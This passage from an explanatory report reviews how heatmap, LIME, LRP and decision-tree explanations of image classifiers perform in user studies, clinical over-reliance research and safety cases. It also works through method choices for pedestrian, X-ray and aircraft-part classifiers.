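| Method | Error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 0.127 | 0.901 |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 0.069 | 0.850 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 0.128 | 0.874 |

Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than users of LIME or guided backpropagation, and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users. The differences are small, and all three groups did only somewhat better than random guessing, which has a 50% error rate. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment does not show that any of the methods helped. The display may also have favoured Grad-CAM, because its colours were laid over a clearly visible photograph. The photograph was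 faint in LIME's display and missing from guided backpropagation's. Participants' trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods, so asking users which explanation they liked would not have revealed the difference in performance.

Guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven mathematical measures, but its users did not perform best. Kares and colleagues also tested, within each group, whether each measure predicted how well people estimated accuracy. Of the 21 comparisons, 12 were statistically significant, and in seven of those a better score went with worse estimates. Deletion and the share of the heatmap inside the object's outline were the best predictors. The comparisons cover only 12 classes, so individual results could change with other pictures.

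Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit safety-critical uses because it scores well on mathematical measures. Its poor results in randomisation tests are evidence against this.

### People find wrong predictions convincing

In a study with nearly 1,000 participants, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people recognise errors. It covered Grad-CAM and three models with built-in explanations, including ProtoTree, the tree whose nodes compare parts of an image with learned examples.

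Kim and colleagues showed participants a prediction with its explanation and asked how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they had to choose the correct prediction for a picture from four options, each with an explanation. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants could not rely on their own knowledge. Participants chose correctly only about 40% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. They still preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

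The results for the example-based models are open to dispute. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hid numbers that the models use. These objections do not apply to the Grad-CAM results in the same way.

In HIVE, the ProtoTree for 200 bird species had 511 decision nodes and paths of up to ten steps. This overwhelmed people in trial runs, so Kim and colleagues asked participants to make only the last two decisions. ProtoTree makes its own predictions, so this is not evidence about trees that imitate another classifier. Kim and colleagues left out global post-hoc explanations, and neither Kares and colleagues nor Adebayo and colleagues tested an extracted tree, so none of these studies shows whether reading such a tree helps people find faults in an image classifier.

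A bad explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions from examples. One group saw explanations, one saw only the predictions, and a control group saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the classifier. The control group predicted the classifier's decisions less well than the group that saw only the predictions, which shows that extra attention to a picture does not by itself improve people's predictions.

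Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP heatmaps improved participants' understanding of a classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its output for new pictures. Kares and colleagues cite a study by Colin and colleagues in which Grad-CAM improved people's predictions for only one of three classifiers.

### Over-reliance among clinicians

Doctors who use a classifier must decide whether to accept its answer for each patient. Many studies have examined how explanations affect this decision, but the evidence is weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies with 861 clinicians in total. The median study had ten participants, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

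The table gives the direction of the results in studies that measured each outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Most studies counted a rise in trust as a success, but more trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. The safety studies examined whether clinicians accepted wrong predictions. In one, clinicians accepted the system's predictions in 86% of cases, even when the researchers had deliberately chosen misclassified ones. That study was the only one in the review to include decision-tree explanations.

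Improved diagnostic accuracy may come from the classifier's prediction rather than the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the classifier's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In a trial during normal work in an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses.

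An explanation can raise the average accuracy of people's decisions while making them catch fewer faults. Suppose a classifier is right about 95 of 100 scans, and doctors accept 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They accept 76 correct answers and catch one of the five errors. If an explanation raises both rates to 90%, they accept 85.5 correct answers and catch half an error on average. The explanation increases the number of good decisions from 77 to 86 but halves the number of errors the doctors catch.

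In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists reading mammograms depended on the AI's suggestions. They made a correct diagnosis 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct, and an incorrect diagnosis 72% of the time when it was incorrect. They often looked at the heatmaps, in many cases before the suggestion itself, but their error did not differ significantly between the experimental groups or with their experience of the task.

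In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human. This suggests that they erred partly because advice directs attention towards whatever supports it. A heatmap that marks the suspected abnormality could easily strengthen that effect.

Some encouraging studies cannot detect over-reliance because they include no incorrect advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared advice with and without marks on the X-ray, and found a benefit for physicians who were not specialists in the task. All the advice was correct, so a physician who followed it blindly would have had a perfect score.

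### When explanations improve decisions

Explanations have been most useful for finding faults when people used them to form a suspicion about the model and then tested it. The clearest case is the horse classifier, where Lapuschkin and colleagues had many pictures and a second classifier for comparison, and could edit the images. A doctor with one scan has none of these, and the heatmap alone gives little basis for rejecting a prediction.

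Having some idea of what might be wrong also helps. Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers to choose pictures that contain the suspected shortcut and to compute the heatmap for the class associated with it. For a hospital tag, the engineer would choose X-rays that show the tag and compute the heatmap for the bone-age class whose training pictures carried it. If the heatmap highlights the tag, the engineer still has to remove the tag and record whether the prediction changes, because the heatmap may also highlight it for a model that doesn't rely on it.

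For decisions about individual patients, the two studies with positive safety results both used designs meant to discourage automatic agreement with the classifier. One slowed the user down, and the other presented contrasting explanations instead of a single argument for the classifier's answer. Counterfactual images show how a picture would have to change to get a different label. In the larger of the comparisons that Ud Din and colleagues rate as low-risk, 118 people without medical expertise also rated these images above LIME and LRP for understanding and satisfaction. Those ratings do not establish that counterfactuals help people catch errors, which requires an experiment with wrong predictions and a group that sees no explanation.

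## Explanations as evidence in safety cases and regulation

A company that wants to put an image classifier into a car or a hospital usually has to convince someone else that the classifier is safe enough. In many industries it does this with a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Explanations can serve as evidence for only some of the claims in that argument.

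### From claim to evidence

A safety case starts from a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For a pedestrian detector, one branch might run as follows:

1. Broad claim: the car brakes for pedestrians on the roads where its maker allows the system to operate.
2. Narrower claim: the classifier does not need a reflective vest to recognise a person.
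3. Argument: if it did, it would miss people once their vests were gone.
4. Evidence: the classifier's outputs for 500 people, each photographed with and without a vest.

A heatmap may have drawn attention to the vests, but the evidence in step 4 comes from running the classifier. If the developer offered the heatmap as evidence, the safety case would also need a claim that the heatmap is faithful to this classifier, and evidence for that claim.

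Lee and colleagues argue that this approach is harder to apply to AI. Engineers developed safety cases for systems built to a specification from well-understood parts, whereas developers find out what a neural network can do after training it. Much of the argument concerns generative AI, whose behaviour varies with the prompt and whose supplier may change it without notice. An image classifier with fixed weights avoids some of these problems because it gives the same output for the same image, but nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like.

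### Which claims an explanation can support

An explanation can help show that no known shortcut drives a decision. The developer lists the suspected shortcuts, searches for others with heatmaps or a global tree, and then removes each one from test images and records how the output changes. The claim must cover only known shortcuts, because reviewers often miss shortcuts they do not already suspect.

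An explanation can also help show that someone has diagnosed a failure. Suppose a car fails to brake for a person standing beside a hedge. An investigator can compute a heatmap for the recorded image, suspect the hedge, and run the classifier on copies of the image with the hedge removed. If the classifier then recognises the person, the investigator has good evidence that the hedge caused the failure. The claim that a retrained classifier no longer fails near hedges needs separate evidence from new images.

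Some safety cases rely on an operator to check individual outputs. A heatmap supports such a safety case only if experiments show that operators who see it reject more of the wrong outputs. Studies of clinicians have so far provided little evidence of this.

No explanation can establish a failure rate. To be 95% confident that a classifier misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 independent, representative test cases with no misses. Sensible-looking heatmaps for all 30,000 would not reduce the number of cases needed, because a classifier can respond to the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer.

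Explanations also cannot cover conditions that nobody sampled. If every image was taken on a dry day, neither a heatmap nor a global tree shows how the classifier responds to spray on the lens.

### Who needs an explanation, and when

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) matches explanations to the people who ask for them. It distinguishes purposes such as checking legal compliance, deciding how much to trust a prediction, and challenging a decision. The table summarises the scheme, which the paper describes as illustrative.

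| Person | Situation | When | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approving a system | Before deployment | Global |
| Service provider | Deploying a system | Before deployment | Global |
| Accident investigator | Examining an incident | Afterwards | Local and global |
| Expert user, such as a doctor | Using it to support a decision | With the prediction | Local and global |
| End user, such as a driver | Using the system | With the prediction | Local |
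| Person affected, such as a patient | Challenging a decision | With the prediction | Local |

A legal challenge may also require a local explanation later. McDermid and colleagues doubt that an explanation during the journey would be useful to drivers in practice, and see more value in methods that help investigators after an accident.

Under the scheme, regulators and providers need global explanations of image classifiers, but of the four methods only the decision tree provides one. A regulator who receives a set of heatmaps has many local explanations, which together may not form a global one.

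McDermid and colleagues also hold that these methods describe a model without justifying its decisions. A heatmap may show that a classifier recognised a pedestrian by the legs, but it cannot show that relying on legs is acceptable in streets where parked cars often hide them. The people who chose the training images, and who decided how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one pedestrian, have to justify those choices.

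### A safety argument for a ventilator model

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) uses explanations as part of a worked safety argument. It shares three of its four authors with the 2021 paper, so the two are not independent. Its example is a convolutional network that uses 25 pieces of patient data to predict whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long prolongs the patient's risk of pneumonia.

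The argument uses explanations at three points:

- **Choosing the training data.** Jia and colleagues trained one network with, and one without, patients whose tube doctors had later had to reinsert. For one test patient, the network trained with these cases wrongly predicted that the patient was ready. Influence functions placed three of these cases among the 15 most harmful examples, and the researchers left such patients out.
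- **Checking what the network relies on.** They averaged DeepLIFT attributions over the whole dataset. Patients' alertness, the oxygen fraction and the ventilator mode ranked highest, while ethnicity, gender and age came out near zero. Medical literature and clinicians agreed with this ranking.
- **Checking robustness.** They searched for small changes to one patient's data that would reverse the prediction. Each of the three examples they list changes at least five features.

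Each result gives limited support. The first concerns one test patient. In the third, failing to find a smaller change does not prove that none exists, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient is too few. The clinicians' agreement with the ranking shows that they find it plausible, but it supports the safety claim only if DeepLIFT is faithful to this network. Jia and colleagues defend their choice of DeepLIFT with general reasons, such as its handling of saturation, but report no test of its faithfulness on this network.

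A ranking of features by importance can nevertheless reveal differences between models that accuracy does not. McDermid and colleagues compared two networks for the same task, with accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1%. DeepLIFT gave age and gender almost no importance in the first network and more in the second, a difference that a regulator would want to ask about. McDermid and colleagues add that a model that ignores such features may still be biased.

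Much of this would be harder with photographs because a single pixel, unlike a patient's age, doesn't mean the same thing in every case. A clinician can judge whether age should matter but can't do this for a pixel, and averaging a pixel's attribution across images doesn't make sense. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that highlighted regions may not match concepts people find meaningful, and suggest concept-based methods such as TCAV for images. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but insufficient on their own, and that a model like theirs would often need clinical trials as well.

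### SMIRK, a safety case without explanations

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. The safety case covers rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

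When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects images that differ too much from the training data. SMIRK brakes if the object passes both checks and satisfies simple rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground.

Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK's models do not explain their outputs. The safety case instead consists of 34 documents and other items, which include:

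- written requirements with numerical limits, and formal inspections of the requirements and the data specification
- automated checks that the images cover the required distances, positions and types of people
- tests on 208,884 images that the developers had not used, run by engineers who had not built the network
- simulated drives with the whole system.

The table gives two results from the independent image tests.

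| Measure | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved that problem. It also multiplied the misses within 50 metres by about 18, but they stayed within the limit. In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the car hit the pedestrian at almost its original speed of 16 metres per second.

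Over all distances, the anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses, and 2,546 of them were images of a man. The only man in these test images was a construction worker, while the men in the development images wore casual or business clothes. SMIRK still avoided a collision in all four listed drives with him. The counts do not show whether the detector reacted to his clothes, their colours or something else. An explanation of the anomaly detector could suggest a cause, and tests with different clothes could confirm it.

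SMIRK is far simpler than a commercial system, and a limit of 7% would be hard to defend on a real road. But it shows that developers can build a full safety case around tests, requirements and a restricted range of use, without using heatmaps.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her argument has two main premises:

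1. Post-hoc explanations are unfaithful by construction. If an explanation matched the model completely, nobody would need the original model. In a phrase that Jia and colleagues quote, such explanations "must be wrong".
2. Interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes, so people who choose them need not give up accuracy.

From these she concludes that high-stakes uses should prefer interpretable models.

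The claim that explanations are unfaithful by construction fits surrogate models best. A global decision tree that gives the same label as the classifier on 91% of images misrepresents it on the other 9%, and the reader may not know which ones. The claim fits gradients less well, because a saliency map is not meant to replace the classifier and can be exactly right about the effect of tiny changes to the image. A stronger objection to heatmaps is that they leave out too much.

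An incomplete explanation can still be useful. For example, LRP heatmaps drew attention to the source tag in the horse pictures. The first premise is therefore a good objection to treating a heatmap as proof, but a weaker objection to using one to decide what to test.

In the ventilator study, the convolutional network had an area under the ROC curve of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and 0.808 for a decision tree. This counts against the premise that interpretable models are as accurate as opaque ones, though more work on the interpretable models might have narrowed the gap. Opacity alone did not improve accuracy, since an ordinary neural network (0.784) and a random forest (0.748) both scored below the single tree.

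Those models used named measurements. For photographs, an "interpretable" model is usually a neural network that finds concepts or typical parts, followed by a simple final stage, as in tree-structured networks such as ProtoTree. Some of these come close to black boxes in accuracy on benchmarks such as bird species identification, but a person can read only the final stage. Counting partial interpretability therefore makes the premise easier to defend for images, but also makes it a weaker reason to trust the model.

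Jia and colleagues agree with Rudin that high-stakes uses should prefer interpretable models when accuracy is similar. When the interpretable model is less accurate, they and McDermid and colleagues see a trade-off, because its extra errors can injure people. Suppose a black box misses 10 of every 10,000 pedestrians in tests and an interpretable model misses 30. The interpretable model is safer only if reading it lets developers remove more than 20 of those misses, or if the black box has hidden faults that would cause more than 20 extra misses per 10,000 pedestrians on real roads. The possibility of hidden faults is Rudin's strongest argument, because tests cannot rule out faults that appear only in untested conditions.

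How much a readable model helps also depends on who reads it and how much time they have. A doctor with ten minutes may notice that a model has ignored a fracture. During an emergency stop nobody has time to look, so a readable model helps only if engineers inspect it before deployment.

### What the rules ask as of December 2026

The laws and standards discussed here require understandable outputs, human control or sufficient evidence of safety, and let developers choose the technique. None of them requires a saliency map, LIME, LRP or a global decision tree, and the EU's AI Act does not name any of these methods.

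Three articles of the AI Act, in the text adopted in 2024, bear most directly on explanations:

- Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available, and must stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it.
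- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

A heatmap might help a provider meet Articles 13 and 14 if users can interpret it correctly. It would not satisfy Article 86 by itself, because it doesn't show what part the system played in a human decision or why the person in charge accepted the output.

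The obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's reprint of the official text. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates. Rules for the uses in Annex III of the act, such as recruitment and some biometric systems, apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Article 86 applies only to Annex III systems, so it does not cover a classifier that counts as high-risk solely because it is part of a medical device.

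Developers also lack most of the technical standards that would specify these duties. A system that conforms to a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the act that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

**Road vehicles.** The AI Act leaves cars mainly to the EU's own vehicle legislation, so Articles 13 and 14 do not directly govern a braking system. International standards are more relevant. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, as when a working camera and network fail to recognise a person in dark clothes. Developers who follow it identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk, and search for dangerous scenarios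 they do not yet know about. Borg and colleagues, who worked from a draft, note that each organisation must decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance specific to AI, including on training data, testing and the safety argument. Explanations can contribute to such an argument, for example by helping engineers find what triggered a failure.

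**Aviation.** *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research up to 2020 and found no existing method for certifying machine-learning software. It mentions early guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The second edition of EASA's guidance, published in 2024, separates explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for people who use a system in operation, much as McDermid and colleagues do. It sets objectives for both but does not prescribe any of the four methods. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications.

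The regulation of machinery has moved in the same direction as that of cars and aircraft. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the 2026 amendment shifted machinery to the part of the AI Act's product list that leaves AI mainly to each sector's own rules. Machinery law would therefore mainly govern a classifier that stops a saw when it detects a hand.

International guidance for medical software calls for evidence that the output relates to the patient's condition, that the software works correctly, and that the results are clinically meaningful. Jia and colleagues think explanations can help show that predictions rest on relevant clinical factors, but can't help check the software itself. In 2024, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles on transparency, which say manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use,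 performance and limitations, as well as its logic when available. The principles don't mention any of the four methods.

The EU AI Act's duties for medical devices could still change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the medical-device rules and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. That list determines whether Articles 13 and 14 apply directly to an X-ray classifier.

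## Choosing a method for a given safety question

Laws and standards leave developers to decide which explanation technique, if any, suits a given safety question. The procedure and three recommendations below are inferences from studies that mostly tested one method or one property at a time, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

### A procedure

All seven steps come before anyone looks at an explanation of the real classifier.

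1. Write down the question and the decision that depends on it. "Is the classifier trustworthy?" is too vague to test. "Does it still recognise pedestrians when the road markings are gone, and is it fit for release if not?" can be tested.
2. Check what access is available: weights, training images, probabilities or only labels, and how many queries the supplier allows.
3. Rule out methods whose assumptions fail. LIME cannot isolate a cue thinner than its superpixels, for example, and a global tree needs features that mean the same thing in every image.
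4. Fix the settings, including the output to explain, the baseline or fill, the rules, the random seeds and the colour scale.
5. Plant a fault in a copy of the model and check that the method can tell this copy from one without the fault.
6. Choose a second method that works in a different way.
7. Decide which finding would block release.

Fixing a test's settings before seeing the results matters because different settings can support opposite conclusions. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers and ran deletion tests on a heatmap method suited to each. When removed pixels were set to zero, a vision transformer explained by attention rollout scored 0.211, and three networks explained by Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 (lower is better). When removed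 pixels were given a blurred fill instead, the order reversed.

Software defaults are not a safe guide to choosing a baseline. *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the documentation for the popular explanation library Captum, suggests that an all-zero baseline can work for many tasks, but Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image.

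Planting a known fault in a model tests whether a method can detect that kind of fault in that kind of model. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, tested SpRAy, which groups LRP heatmaps, on small pictures from ten classes. They paired each class with another and trained two networks per pair, one on clean pictures and one on pictures where half of those in one class had a 2-by-2-pixel grey square in the corner. They repeated this five times. The networks trained with the square always did worse when it appeared on the other class, so they had learned the shortcut. SpRAy's warning score, which measures how cleanly the groups of heatmaps separate, rose considerably for some of the faulty networks but not all. A low score would therefore not have shown that a network was sound, even with a simple mark and a recommended mix of LRP rules.

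The second method should not repeat the first one's calculation. In a ReLU network, gradient times input and the basic rule of LRP give the same result, so their agreement adds no evidence. Jia, Zhao and Li used RISE as their second method. RISE needs only black-box access because it covers random parts of an image and gives high values to the parts that tend to be visible when the output is high. All four networks had deletion scores of about 0.1 with RISE, better than with the methods suited to their design. This may be partly because RISE and the deletion test both remove parts of the image. An engineer can still use a fast white-box method on every image and a slower removal method, such as RISE, on a sample.

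A decision to block release should be based on a change in the classifier's output, not on a heatmap alone. A suspicious heatmap is a good reason to run more tests, but testers shouldn't skip those tests because a heatmap looks reassuring.

### The four families compared

| | Saliency maps | LIME | LRP | Global decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which pixels would change the class score if they changed slightly? | Which regions does the output depend on when regions are removed? | How does the class score divide among the pixels? | Which general rule imitates the classifier? |
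| Access | White-box | Black-box, with probabilities | White-box, with a rule for every layer | Black-box, plus features for every image |
| Output | A number for each pixel | A weight for each region | A share of the score for each pixel | Yes/no tests leading to labels |
| Cost per image | One backward pass, or 20 to 300 for Integrated Gradients | About 1,000 runs of the classifier | One forward and one backward pass | One run for each of the thousands of images used to grow the tree |
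| Main settings | Score or probability, sign, baseline, added noise | Superpixels, fill, kernel width, number of copies, seed | Rule for each layer | Features, images, size limit |
| Typical failure | Blank where the score has levelled off | Misses cues that are smaller than a region or survive the fill | Same map for different classes under positive-only rules | High average fidelity hides a rare, dangerous class |

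The question and the typical failure given for saliency maps are those of the plain gradient, not of Integrated Gradients.

### A pedestrian classifier and road markings

Suppose a car maker has full access to a convolutional network that recognises pedestrians. Many people in the training photographs are on zebra crossings, and the maker wants to know before release whether the network relies on the stripes.

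To answer this question alone, the maker can paint the stripes out of test photographs and count how many pedestrians the network then misses, without using any of the four methods. Painting over the road may itself cause misses, so the maker should also paint over an equally large patch of plain road as a control. If the network recognised 1,000 people in the original photographs, then missed 40 of them without the stripes and 8 in the control, about 32 of the misses are due to removing the stripes.

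An explanation is useful for finding other markings that nobody has thought to test, such as arrows, stop lines or the words painted on a bus lane. The best choice for this search is to run LRP on the whole test set and then apply SpRAy to the heatmaps. LRP takes little enough computation to run on every image, and SpRAy has already exposed one unsuspected mark, the source tag on the horse pictures. The usual mix of the epsilon, gamma and pixel rules is a sensible starting point. The maker should also compute maps for "cyclist" to check that they differ from those for "pedestrian". If a group of heatmaps concentrates on the road surface, the maker can paint out whatever those photographs have in common.

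Heatmap methods that multiply by pixel values can highlight bright areas such as white paint whether or not the network uses them, so the planted fault should be a white marking. The maker could train one copy of the network on photographs where an added white arrow appears mostly beside pedestrians, and another on photographs where the arrow is equally common with and without pedestrians. If the LRP maps highlight the arrow just as strongly for both copies, they cannot be used to tell whether the network relies on white paint.

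The other methods have these disadvantages:

- The plain gradient describes slight changes in brightness, whereas a missing crossing is a large change. Integrated Gradients covers large changes, but from a black baseline it has the same problem with white paint.
- LIME's default fill would leave a white stripe white if the stripe formed its own superpixel. Running LIME on 10,000 photographs would also take ten million classifications, or about five and a half hours at 500 per second.
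- A global tree might contain the test "is there a crossing?" only because crossings and pedestrians occur together.

LIME is a good second method if the maker draws the regions around the markings and fills them with the colour of the surrounding road. Running it on a sample of 200 photographs would take under seven minutes.

A vision transformer would instead need a version of LRP such as AttnLRP. If LRP fails the planted-fault test, the maker could try Integrated Gradients with a blurred baseline, but would have to test it the same way.

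The maker might decide to block release unless it is 95% confident that removing the markings loses fewer than 1% of detections. That requires 299 randomly chosen pairs of photographs with no detection lost, or 473 pairs with one lost.

Even a classifier that passes will meet roads and weather that the tests did not cover, so the car also needs runtime monitoring. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, developed a monitor whose rules people can read. It groups images by named conditions, such as weather, street type, time of day and image contrast, and learns in which groups the perception system tends to make mistakes. On the road, it warns when current conditions resemble one of those groups. In their tests on driving data, it improved safety more than existing monitors did while keeping the system available. The rules describe when the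 system fails but not how it reaches its output, so they do not replace the test with the stripes removed. The maker could, however, add "no visible road markings" to the list of conditions.

Salvi and colleagues also attach a margin of error to the error rate r in a group of n images. At 95% confidence it is

margin = 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

For an error rate of 2% in 400 images, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. The formula is unreliable when a group contains no errors, because it gives a margin of zero however few images there are. With 100 images and no errors, the true rate could still be about 3%.

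### A disputed X-ray result

In one example, a hospital sends X-rays to a supplier's online classifier, which gives a probability of 0.91 for a collapsed lung. The radiologist sees no collapse and suspects that the classifier has reacted to a chest tube. The hospital has only black-box access, which rules out saliency maps and layer-wise relevance propagation. It could build a global decision tree from thousands of earlier X-rays, but the tree's prediction might differ from the classifier's on the one image in dispute.

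That leaves LIME, with settings other than its defaults. The radiologist can divide the image into ten regions: three zones in each lung, the heart, the tube, the hospital's tag and everything else. Hiding or showing each region gives 1,024 combinations, about as many as the 1,000 random copies that LIME makes by default. The hospital can therefore submit every combination, so the result doesn't depend on the random seed. If it weights the combinations equally and doesn't penalize large coefficients, each coefficient is the mean output with the region visible minus the mean with it hidden.

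The same 1,024 results show whether the tube matters only in combination with something else, which the coefficients alone cannot show. The hospital should repeat the procedure with a second fill, such as a blur instead of the neighbouring regions' median colour. If the two fills identify different regions, the hospital should draw no conclusion.

The hospital cannot retrain the classifier to plant a fault, but it can plant one in the outputs by having its own software add 0.3 to the returned probability whenever the tag is visible. The tag's coefficient should then rise by exactly 0.3. This checks only the software. To test how LIME handles cues that interact, the hospital can add 0.3 only when both the tag and the tube are visible. Each coefficient then rises by 0.15, and the hospital can see whether its staff notice from the full results that the increase requires both cues.

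A second method of a different kind is hard to find with so little access. The best substitute is a real X-ray of the same patient, taken before doctors inserted the tube or after they removed it. The patient's condition may have changed between the two X-rays, but the classifier could receive such an image in normal use.

Before submitting any copies, the hospital should write down what it will do with the result. It could decide that if hiding the tube brings the probability below the supplier's threshold and hiding any lung zone does not, it will disregard the classifier's output for this patient and report a fault to the supplier. That result would show that the output depended on the tube, but a radiologist or a further scan would still have to determine whether the lung has collapsed.

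The choice would change if the supplier granted white-box access or agreed to run Integrated Gradients or LRP itself. It would also change if the service returned only labels, because LIME would then be informative only if the label changed for some of the copies, which might not happen. An online classifier may change without notice, so the hospital should resubmit the original image at the end and confirm that the output is still 0.91.

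One disputed image cannot show how often the problem occurs, so the hospital also needs results by subgroup. Suppose the classifier gave false alarms for 12 of 150 earlier patients who had a tube but no collapsed lung (8%), and for 12 of 600 who had neither (2%). Salvi and colleagues' formula gives margins of error of 4.3 and 1.1 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison would give the hospital stronger grounds for a complaint to the supplier than any heatmap.

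### The rule for rejecting aircraft parts

An assessor wants to know the general rule a classifier uses to reject defective aircraft parts. The factory already records named features for each part, such as the length of any crack, the depth of any pit, and the distance to the nearest bolt hole.

Of the four methods, only a global decision tree produces a general rule, and the features it needs already exist here. They come from measurements rather than the classifier's activations, so black-box access is enough. The tree might show that the classifier rejects a part if a crack is longer than 0.4 mm, or if a pit is deeper than 0.1 mm and lies close to a hole. The assessor can compare such limits with the engineering requirements.

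The features should also include things that ought not to matter, such as the camera station, the lamp and the production batch. Without them, the tree cannot express a rule like "reject anything photographed at station 3". If such a rule appears, it may only reflect a correlation, perhaps because station 3 receives more damaged parts. The assessor can check this by having the same parts photographed at two stations.

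Three settings need particular care:

- A limit of five levels keeps the tree short enough to read in full.
- The images used to measure fidelity should come from different production batches from those used to grow the tree. Jia, Zhao and Li kept all wafers from one manufacturing lot together for a similar reason. Wafers from the same lot tend to have similar defects, so a random split would have made their networks look better than they were.
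- The assessor should measure fidelity separately on defective parts that the classifier accepts, which are its most dangerous errors.

To test the decision-tree method, the factory can train a copy of the classifier to reject parts lit by a certain lamp. The assessor can then check whether the lamp appears in the copy's tree. Applying Grad-CAM or LIME to images of a few hundred rejected parts can also show whether the classifier responds to the damaged area or to something missing from the list of features.

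Heatmaps would be a poor first choice because the assessor would have to infer the rule from thousands of pictures. They can also be too coarse for small defects. The last layer of one network in the wafer study was a 2 by 2 grid, so Grad-CAM could show little more than which quarter of the wafer mattered. LRP gives finer detail and SpRAy can group the heatmaps, but a group of similar heatmaps does not give the assessor a limit such as 0.4 mm.

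If no readable tree reaches the required fidelity, the assessor should conclude that no short rule based on these features describes the classifier's behaviour, and should not approve the classifier based on a tree that fits badly. If a small tree does fit well, the assessor should ask why the factory needs the classifier. A tree trained on the true labels might be as accurate, and it would make the decisions itself instead of approximating how the classifier makes them.

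The classifier still needs tests on parts with defects of known type and size, whatever the tree shows, with the miss rate reported for each type. The assessor could decide in advance to refuse approval if the miss rate for any type exceeds its limit, or if the classifier's output changes with the lamp. Once the classifier is in use, the factory could send a part to a human inspector whenever the tree and the classifier disagree. This would not catch defects that both miss.

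### Software in 2026

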